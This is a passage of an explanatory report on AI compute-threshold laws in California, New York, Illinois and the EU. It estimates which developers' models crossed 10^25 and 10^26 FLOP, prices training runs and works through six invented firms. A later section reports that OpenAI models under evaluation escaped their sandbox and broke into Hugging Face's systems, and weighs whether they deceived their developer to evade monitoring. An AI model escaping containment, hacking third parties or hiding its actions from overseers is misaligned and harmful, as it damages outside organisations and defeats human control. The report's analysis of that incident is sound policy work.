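A data centre also needs a licence if it starts to serve such customers after its chips are installed. Data centres that were already serving them have until February 17, 2027, which is 90 days from November 19, to obtain one. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

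### What a firm may still have to answer

None of these rules makes a firm report to the US government merely because it owns or rents a large amount of computing power. The export rule comes closest. It generally requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts shipments to companies with US headquarters if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exporter might therefore have to report a shipment to an American firm's own data centre in Singapore, but not chips that stay in the United States.

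The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report on matters such as energy and water use. About 400 H100s would reach that threshold. The requirement applies whether or not a data centre does AI work.

A cloud customer is more likely to face questions from its provider. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres must investigate their customers, including direct and indirect ownership by companies or people in the listed countries. A provider might reasonably ask:

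- where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
- who owns or controls the customer
- how many chips it wants, and at which sites
- whether it will pass the capacity on to anyone else
- what it will use the chips for

The last question also has an older basis. In May 2025, Commerce warned companies about providing access to advanced chips for training AI models for military-intelligence or weapons purposes in China, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. A provider that never asks about a customer's purpose would struggle to show that it had heeded the warning.

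Most customers will have little to report. A German furniture maker that rents 50 H100s in Malaysia to fine-tune a model may have to fill in a form about its owners, and can then carry on. A subsidiary of a Chinese group that rents 1,000 H100s at the same site would use about 15.8 million units of processing performance. Unless the subsidiary used the chips for a recommender system, the data centre would probably need a licence to serve it, even if the subsidiary never trained a model.

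## Which developers have crossed the lines

xAI and Anthropic have probably each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI and Google probably have too, though no published figure shows it. Twelve developers appear to have reached 10^25 by mid-2025, and there are likely more now.

Nearly all the figures for training compute are outsiders' estimates. The big AI laboratories generally keep the number secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). SB 53 doesn't require developers to include it in their transparency reports, and in the EU providers report it to the Commission, not to the public.

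The most detailed public source is Epoch AI's list of 33 models estimated to have used at least 10^25 FLOP. Its newest entries date from mid-2025, so a company that appears below a threshold here may have crossed it since.

### Above 10^26

The clearest case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on the training time, the available hardware, and public statements by xAI and Musk. Grok-3 would fall below the American threshold only if that estimate were more than four times too high. In an undated overview, Epoch AI puts the next model, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and calls it the largest known training run.

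Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that Grok 4 did not perform markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

The evidence is weaker for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but labels the figure speculative. It started from an estimate for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and judged how far Anthropic was likely to have scaled up since. The probable range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so Opus 4 could be on either side of the line.

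OpenAI's highest figure on the list is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI inferred this figure from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried the method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put GPT-4.5 as low as 2.9 × 10^25 or as high as 1.4 × 10^26.

Epoch AI later concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, counting only the final training run. With experiments included, the total for GPT-5 was probably higher. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had worked out how to scale up the later stages of training. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, which are the most likely of its models to have exceeded 10^26.

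Google's highest figure is 5.0 × 10^25, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which it announced in December 2023. Doubling that would reach 10^26, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A Google model has very likely crossed the line by now. But this is an inference from a general trend, and Anthropic's recent figures show that such inferences can be far off.

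### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some took considerably less. His post gives no totals for individual models.

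The forum user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This makes the figure more useful for judging legal status, because SB 53 counts reinforcement learning too. Neither the reported clarification nor SB 53 addresses synthetic data.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who makes his own estimates of training compute, said the statement was consistent with a total above 10^26 for Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. These are guesses, and an earlier one may have been too high. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series but now thinks some Opus models were below 10^26, which would mean his guess was at least three times too high for those models.

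McCandlish's statement covers models released in 2026, so it does not directly contradict Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4. But it makes a figure above 10^26 for a 2025 model look less likely. It also exposes a weakness in estimates based on test scores. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train, its models score higher for the same compute, and outsiders who don't know about the improvement will overestimate its compute.

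IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than other developers, although it cannot see their data. If that is right, a rival's model of similar ability may well have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, so Anthropic's figures are not a reliable guide to OpenAI's or Google's.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer published a curve of the company's pre-training loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. The curve can't show whether a model is above or below a legal compute threshold, because two developers can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute.

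### Between 10^25 and 10^26

The table gives the highest numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list for each developer with no model estimated above 10^26. It leaves out models that were still in training.

| Developer | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Estimated from test scores |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Estimated from hardware details and test scores |
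| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Disclosed by the developer; a calculation from model size and training data agrees |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Estimated from test scores |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | Calculated from model size and training data |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimated from the training cluster, test scores and details of an earlier model |
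| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Calculated from model size and training data |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Calculated from model size and training data |
| Aramco | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | Calculated from model size and training data, low precision |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Disclosed by the developer |

Inflection and Meta published their own compute totals, Meta in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Inflection's total is right at the EU's threshold, which a model must exceed to be presumed to pose systemic risk. The figures for Huawei and Aramco are so close to the threshold that a 10% error could change whether either company has crossed it.

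Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is the only firm in the table whose main business isn't technology. Its presence there shows that a very rich company in another industry can cross a compute threshold if it decides to train a large model from scratch.

Eight models on the list have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its video model Veo 3. Epoch AI includes them because they perform well and their developers have enough hardware. For example, it thinks Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably built on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose compute it estimates at 1.6 × 10^25.

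A company in the table has duties under the AI Act only if it also offers the model in the EU, and it may contest the presumption.

### Well-known developers below 10^25

Some of the best-known open-weight models took surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI gives 7.9 × 10^24 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 1.0 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V2. DeepSeek's own figures for its next model, V3, are 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. With the formula for language models, that comes to:

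6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about one-thirtieth of the American one. Both companies have released newer models since, so the figures are weak evidence of where they stand at the end of 2026.

Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware to train a model above 10^25 FLOP: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It found such a model developed by every company except Microsoft.

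Image generators tend to take far less compute. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 took less than 10^23 FLOP. Video models take more, and Meta reported slightly under 10^25 for Movie Gen. Epoch AI could not rule out that the Chinese video models Kling and Seedance were above the 10^25 line. They are among 22 models that it believes, but is not confident, are below it.

The Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models is much lower. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* estimated that 324 or more models were likely above it. American developers had made over half of the known models above the threshold and Chinese developers about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which lists 45 from the EU and 41 from the United Kingdom.

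### How many models, and how many companies

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. To forecast how these numbers would grow, they projected how much computing power would go into training AI models each year. They then divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years, and counted the models above each threshold.

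"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both ranges are 90% confidence intervals). The number of new models above each threshold is expected to rise every year. A moving threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, without similar growth.

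A month later, Epoch AI made a projection using a different method. It started from the size of the largest training run and estimated how many other models come close to it. In its main scenario, past trends continue; in the lower one, investment levels off; and in the higher one, investment booms and more developers train at the largest scale.

| Source | Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
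|---|---|---|---|
| Count by Kumar and Manning | April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| List by Epoch AI | Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 with a numerical estimate |
| Forecast by Kumar and Manning | End of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Projection by Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Forecast by Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

The forecasts for 2026 are hard to check because developers publish so little. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the 33 models of mid-2025 would have become about 69 by the end of 2026. That figure is within Kumar and Manning's range, but it is an extrapolation.

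Epoch AI's list and overview give estimates above 10^26 for only three models, Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, far fewer than the central forecast of 24. Secrecy may explain much of the gap. McCandlish's disclosure suggests another reason, at least for Anthropic: the forecasts assumed that developers would keep using more compute for each new generation of models, but Anthropic made much of its progress in 2026 without passing 10^26.

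The forecasts also count models differently from the laws. Epoch AI counts each new training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, as one model. Under SB 53, one training run could require several transparency reports, because each substantially modified version needs its own.

Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and three of them, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made 19. If there are 150 models above 10^25 in a few years, many will be new releases from companies that had already crossed the line.

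### How one model brings a company under the law

One frontier model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and the definition quoted by the California Department of Technology sets no end date for that status. Under that wording, xAI would still be a frontier developer because of Grok-3 even if every model it trained afterwards were smaller.

Training one frontier model does not make a developer's other models frontier models. Suppose that Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations, which is Nesov's working assumption, and that one of Anthropic's Opus models took 6 × 10^25. Fable would give Anthropic all the company-wide duties of a large frontier developer. Anthropic would have to publish a transparency report for Fable but not for the Opus model, however capable the Opus model was.

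The same Opus model would be at six times the EU's 10^25 line, so the presumption of systemic risk would apply to it.

McCandlish's disclosure therefore means that SB 53's duties tied to individual models may cover only a few of Anthropic's products, not that the company is exempt from the law. Anthropic can still publish safety information about the others, as it did before any law required it.

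### Evidence that companies accept being covered

The California Department of Technology's page on SB 53 gives the legal definitions but doesn't list the companies that meet them. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), included "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices California still faced.

A company's own compliance documents can be better evidence that the law covers it than an estimate of its compute. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" written for the act. Only large frontier developers need one, so Anthropic evidently considers itself covered. A general safety policy is weaker evidence, because several laboratories had published one before SB 53 existed.

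New York's register should eventually be more useful, but large developers have until January 1, 2027 to file, so a company that has not registered by early December may simply be waiting to file.

In the EU, providers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. Several of them had no model on Epoch AI's list. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models of any size, so signing is not evidence that a company has a model above 10^25 FLOP.

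The code's third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. xAI signed only that chapter, which suggests it expected to have such a model. Meta refused to sign any of the code, although it had trained Llama 3.1 405B with nearly four times the threshold compute. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that declines must still comply with the act.

### Above the compute line but below the revenue line

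No developer is publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations without also passing $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all far above the revenue line. xAI might have been a borderline case on its own, but SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliates such as SpaceX, which takes in billions of dollars a year.

Such a developer could exist without outsiders knowing. A young laboratory with plenty of investors' money and few sales would not have to produce a transparency report until it released a frontier model. Before then, it might have nothing to file unless it had a critical safety incident.

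## Why most businesses fall below, case by case

Even a company that trains a model from scratch usually falls short of 10^26 operations by a factor of hundreds or thousands, in large part because of the price of chips.

### What it costs to reach each threshold

Performing 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation would take 70 million H100-hours, or 32,500 chips running continuously for 90 days. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $140 million.

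| Threshold | H100s for 90 days | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.74 an hour | B200s for 90 days | Cost at $9.52 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 33 | $140,000 | $190,000 | 14 | $290,000 |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | $14 million | $19 million | 1,430 | $29 million |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | $140 million | $190 million | 14,300 | $290 million |

Two dollars an hour is low for late 2026. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 on one index of actual transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At the advertised price, 10^26 operations would cost about $250 million.

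The newer B200 does not make a threshold cheaper to reach at these prices. It is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts its rental price at $9.52 an hour on November 28, about 3.5 times the H100's October price. The comparison is rough because the two prices come from different weeks and perhaps from different kinds of index. The market is also unsettled, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late November. If the H100 fell back to $1.70 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would still cost about $120 million.

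Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million was much lower. At their price of $1.80 an hour, it implies about 39 million GPU-hours. To reach the threshold within that many GPU-hours, a developer would need 72% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, but only about 36% with 8-bit numbers. Large runs usually achieve less than 72%, so $70 million is possible for a developer that trains in 8-bit format and finds cheap chips.

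These figures exclude staff, data and experiments. Denain and Wu found that less than half of what developers spend on research computing goes to final training runs, so the whole project costs considerably more.

A single server with eight H100s running at 40% utilisation performs almost exactly 10^23 operations in a year. It would need about 100 years to reach 10^25 and about 1,000 years to reach 10^26.

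A firm that doesn't know its utilisation can start from its rental bill. Even at 100% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 10^26 operations would take 14 million H100-hours, which cost about $24 million at $1.70 an hour. A firm that has spent less than this renting H100s, at that price or more, can't have reached the American threshold on them. The corresponding amounts are $2.4 million for 10^25 and $24,000 for 10^23. The bill doesn't cover computing on chips the firm owns, which also counts.

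### How many businesses use AI, and how many train it

About a quarter of American businesses with employees use AI. The US Census Bureau surveys a sample of them every two weeks, and the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% by November 1, 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

AI use varies a lot by industry. In the spring of 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculates from the bureau's data that by early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with between 21% and 34% in the smaller size groups. Firms with 250 or more employees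 make up 0.9% of American firms but 56.2% of employment, according to TechInformed.

In the EU, 20% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The share was 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu.

Other measures are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) traces a figure of 55.9% for that month to the payment company Ramp, which counts purchases in its own sample of American businesses. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found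 that 69% of their firms used AI.

These surveys measure use, and a firm can answer yes without having trained anything. The Census Bureau's core question covers AI in "any of its business functions". Since October 19, 2026, following an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI, but the results have barely changed. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026) used a longer set of questions and found that the most common tasks for generative AI were writing or editing, at 85%, followed by searching for information and analysing documents. Businesses do all of these with models they buy. About 117,000 businesses answered, around 10% of those asked, so the results could be biased if AI users were more or less willing to reply than other businesses.

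Spain's statistics institute, INE, comes closer to counting firms that train models. It reports that 22% of enterprises, probably counting only those that use AI, have AI software developed by their own employees. That still includes programs that only send questions to a bought model, and small forecasting models that take minutes to train. The figure doesn't measure how much compute the firms used.

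Far fewer businesses develop models near the thresholds than use AI. The Census Bureau's sample has about 1.2 million businesses, so if a quarter of them use AI, that makes 300,000 in the sample alone. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes only 12 developers worldwide. Even if that number has since grown tenfold, an ordinary firm would still fall below the thresholds.

### Six questions, in order

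A firm can usually settle its position without calculating anything, as long as it asks the questions in a sensible order:

1. Has the firm trained a model, or does it only use one? Fine-tuning is training. Writing instructions for a model or letting it search company documents is not.
2. Is the model general-purpose? A model that can do only one narrow task falls outside these rules, however much compute it took.
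3. How many operations went into the model? The figures to compare are 10^26 for California, New York and Illinois, and 10^23 and 10^25 for the EU.
4. How much of that computing did the firm do itself? This matters when it started from another company's model.
5. What was the revenue of the whole group in the previous calendar year? This matters only in the American states, and only above 10^26.
6. Where does the firm offer the model? The EU's duties apply if it puts the model on the EU market, and New York's if it develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in the state.

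Most firms can stop after the first question. The exception described earlier is a company that brings a model into the EU after its developer has ruled out use there.

A company that only deploys a frontier model is a customer rather than a developer, even if its revenue exceeds $500 million. Large companies may be tempted to start with revenue because they know they exceed that figure. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) also recommends a threshold analysis for companies that "develop or deploy frontier models", but the analysis is quick for a company that only deploys one.

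### Six invented firms

"No duties" in this table means none under the compute-threshold laws. The three American states give the same answer in every case.

| Firm | Its own training compute | Test that decides | American states | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with a bought chatbot | None | Training or use | No duties | No duties |
| Software firm that fine-tunes an open model | 2.4 × 10^21 | Its own share of the compute | Probably no duties | No duties |
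| Bank with a small language model | 8.4 × 10^22 | Total in the US, kind of model in the EU | No duties | Possibly documentation |
| Biotech company with a protein model | 1.8 × 10^23 | Total in the US, kind of model in the EU | No duties | Probably no duties |
| Start-up that pre-trains a large model | 3 × 10^25 | Total | No duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| Subsidiary of a technology group | 1.5 × 10^26 | Group revenue in the US, total in the EU | All duties | Systemic-risk duties |

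The hospital has $1.2 billion in revenue and pays a software company for a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments. The chatbot sends each question through an API, a connection between two programs, to a model running on the model developer's computers. The hospital has not trained a model, so it falls below the threshold regardless of its revenue or the number of questions.

National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) advises healthcare organisations to check whether they or their vendors are frontier developers, but says most vendors won't be. A vendor that only built a product around someone else's model probably isn't one. The company that trained the model may well be, but its duties don't pass to the vendor or to the hospital using the product.

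The software firm has 120 employees and sells a tool for reviewing contracts. It downloads an open-weight model with 200 billion active parameters, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes all of them on 2 billion tokens of legal text:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The firm's own computing takes about 1,700 H100-hours and costs about $4,600 at $2.74 an hour. The firm falls below the American threshold because this computing is only 1/42,000 of it, even though the model is general-purpose and its total compute exceeds the threshold. The firm also falls below the cutoff under the EU's one-third rule, because a third of the original compute is 4 × 10^25 operations, about 17,000 times what the firm used.

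The EU answer is more certain than the California one because the Commission has published the one-third figure. A court in California could still adopt Curl's reading of SB 53 and treat the firm as a frontier developer, but the firm would then have only the lighter duties because its revenue is far below $500 million.

The bank has $20 billion in revenue and trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, so that confidential documents stay on its own machines. That takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $160,000 in chip rental. In the American states, the bank isn't covered because this total is less than a thousandth of the threshold. The bank could easily afford the $190 million that 10^26 operations would cost, but it has little reason to spend the money when it can buy access to a better model. This probably explains why so few rich companies outside the technology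 industry have trained a model at that scale.

The bank's total is 16% below the EU's 10^23 figure, but that figure is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. If the model can summarise reports, draft letters and answer questions on many subjects, it probably is general-purpose.

The bank may still have no duties if it uses the model only internally. Recital 97 of the AI Act excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts internal memos would be excluded, but one that helps decide who gets a loan would not, and the bank might then have to prepare technical documentation.

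The biotech company trains a model with 15 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of protein sequences, with each amino acid counted as one token. Training takes 1.8 × 10^23 operations and costs about $350,000. While Executive Order 14110 was in force, its separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models would have required the company to report to the Commerce Department. The state laws have no separate threshold for biological models, and the company's total is about 1/560 of their general one. Of the six firms, it is the only one that an American compute threshold would have reached in 2024 but does not reach now.

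In the EU, the protein model is above 10^23 FLOP, but it doesn't meet the Commission's test for a general-purpose model because it produces protein sequences, not language, images or video. The company might have to reassess whether the model qualifies if it added a language model so that scientists could describe the protein they want in plain English. The combined model would generate language, although the company could argue that its task was still narrow.

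The start-up has $40 million in revenue and pre-trains a language model with 3 × 10^25 operations. This costs about $58 million at $2.74 an hour, and its investors have to pay for much of it. The training compute is 30% of California's threshold, so the company has no duties there. But it is three times the EU's threshold, so if the company offers the model in the EU, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. This presumption applies regardless of the company's revenue, though the company can contest it or keep the model off the EU market.

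*California Enacts SB 53* also notes that most small businesses and start-ups are exempt from the act, but they are exempt only because they use too little compute. If the start-up's next model takes four times as much compute, the company will pass 10^26 and have the lighter duties despite its small revenue. Later training of the current model also counts, so the law firm Davis Polk advises companies to monitor their compute over time. This start-up can add almost 7 × 10^25 operations before the American laws apply.

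The subsidiary employs 60 people, has $15 million in revenue and belongs to a technology group that takes in $90 billion a year. It trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer in the American states. The group's revenue makes it a large frontier developer there. In the EU, the group's size makes no difference.

The group's compute does not count towards the subsidiary's. If the subsidiary's model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, the subsidiary would have no duties of its own under the state laws, even if another company in the group had trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

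The EU could be stricter if the subsidiary fine-tuned the other company's model on that company's behalf. The one-third rule would not protect the subsidiary, and the Commission would probably treat the result as a new version of the same model, even if the fine-tuning took only an afternoon.

### Rules on uses and terms from suppliers

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments" or uses sensitive data, as quoted by Davis Polk. Coverage under SB 53 doesn't depend on these factors, but coverage under other laws does, and those laws apply whether training a model took 10^20 operations or 10^26.

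Other legal duties apply regardless of the number of operations. The hospital still has to follow American health privacy law. If its chatbot supplier handles patient records on its behalf, the two need a contract that limits what the supplier can do with them. An American bank that refuses someone a loan has to be able to give its specific reasons, and saying only that the model scored the application too low explains little. The EU AI Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants as high-risk uses, and will place duties on the companies that use such systems and on their suppliers.

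A frontier law can also affect a firm that has no duties under it, through the firm's contracts. A developer can copy the restrictions on use from its transparency report into its terms of service. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report incidents, so a developer has good reason to require its customers to report serious failures quickly.

*California Enacts SB 53* recommends that healthcare organisations assess how their AI vendors comply and revisit the contract terms on developing and deploying AI. Firms in other industries could do the same. A buyer might ask a supplier:

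- which company trained the underlying model, and whether it will say when it replaces that model
- whether the developer has published a transparency report or a safety framework
- which uses the terms forbid, and whether the supplier can cut off access without notice
- how much compute the original training took, if the buyer plans to fine-tune the model heavily
- who holds the parameters of the fine-tuned version

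A firm that downloads an open-weight model often has no supplier to put these questions to. It has to rely on the licence and whatever else the developer published, which may not include the training compute.

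## What the threshold misses and the proposals to move it

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Developers find better training methods, so a powerful model may need less compute than the threshold. Budgets also grow, and over the long run chips do more work per dollar, so more companies can afford to cross the threshold. Both problems came up in the autumn of 2026, when politicians and AI companies argued over whether American frontier laws should use 10^25 operations instead of 10^26.

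### Better methods and bigger budgets

The best-known measurement of progress in training methods is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). It compares more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months.

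At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 27 months, or between 17 months and nearly four years across the range. Over the same 27 months, the largest training runs would grow about 35-fold if they kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports.

Small developers may have gained much less from better methods. The 2024 estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient over those eleven years. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations on small models and could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with compute.

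If they are right, the powerful models that stay below a threshold are more likely to come from well-funded laboratories than from ordinary businesses. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations is consistent with this. But both studies use data that end in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training leading models, so they are weak evidence about the current pace.

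Lowering the threshold would cover more of the efficient models but also more small companies, and raising it would cover fewer of both.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the number was only meant as a first filter, to be followed by a closer review. This answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models better than the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because a regulator can exempt a model after reviewing it, but models below the threshold never get that review.

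The EU's threshold works more like a filter, because providers can contest the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 has no such second stage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, though no law required it to. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" here seems to mean the standard for a reportable incident, not the compute threshold.

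The public broadcaster KQED explains in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* why SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the escape. The law requires a report only if an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

The legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reach a similar result but are less certain. They agree that three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a sort that did not occur. The fourth has no such requirement, but it has three conditions of its own:

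- **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** This is possible, but public accounts don't show whether the models tried to hide what they were doing.
- **It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.** Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this condition. OpenAI was testing hacking skills on a set task, not inviting an attack on a real company.
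- **The incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

Their reading of the evaluation clause is more persuasive than KQED's because the law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". A general exclusion for testing would have needed broader wording. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way, so a similar break-in after January 1, 2027 would raise the same doubts there.

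Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who made the December disclosure about compute, says instead that a California review blamed the law's reliance on the 10^26 threshold.

Training compute could have affected whether the law covered the incident, because the fourth kind of incident has to involve a frontier model. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If both were trained with less than 10^26 operations, the incident fell outside the law regardless of any deception or risk.

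Even so, a lower threshold alone would not have required a report. If the models were below 10^26, a threshold of 10^25 might have made them frontier models, but the break-in would still have had to meet the three conditions. If they were already above 10^26, lowering the threshold would have made no difference.

OpenAI's request for a stronger law also focuses on conduct. In August, the company asked California to make developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover what happened at Hugging Face without requiring injury or deception, as long as the model still counted as a frontier model.

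State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September, Pho reported that Wiener thought Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered smaller models.

### What California's November report recommends

The review McCandlish refers to is a report that California's Government Operations Agency released on November 18, 2026. Newsom ordered it after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, and four outside experts advised the agency.

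The press release, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists these main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Developers should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models.
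- The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- It should also be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of these recommendations concerns the 10^26 threshold. The one on incident reporting fits the explanation that SB 53 defines incidents too narrowly. McCandlish's account could still be right, since the agency may have found faults that its recommendations don't address, but the recommendations don't support the idea that compute was the main reason.

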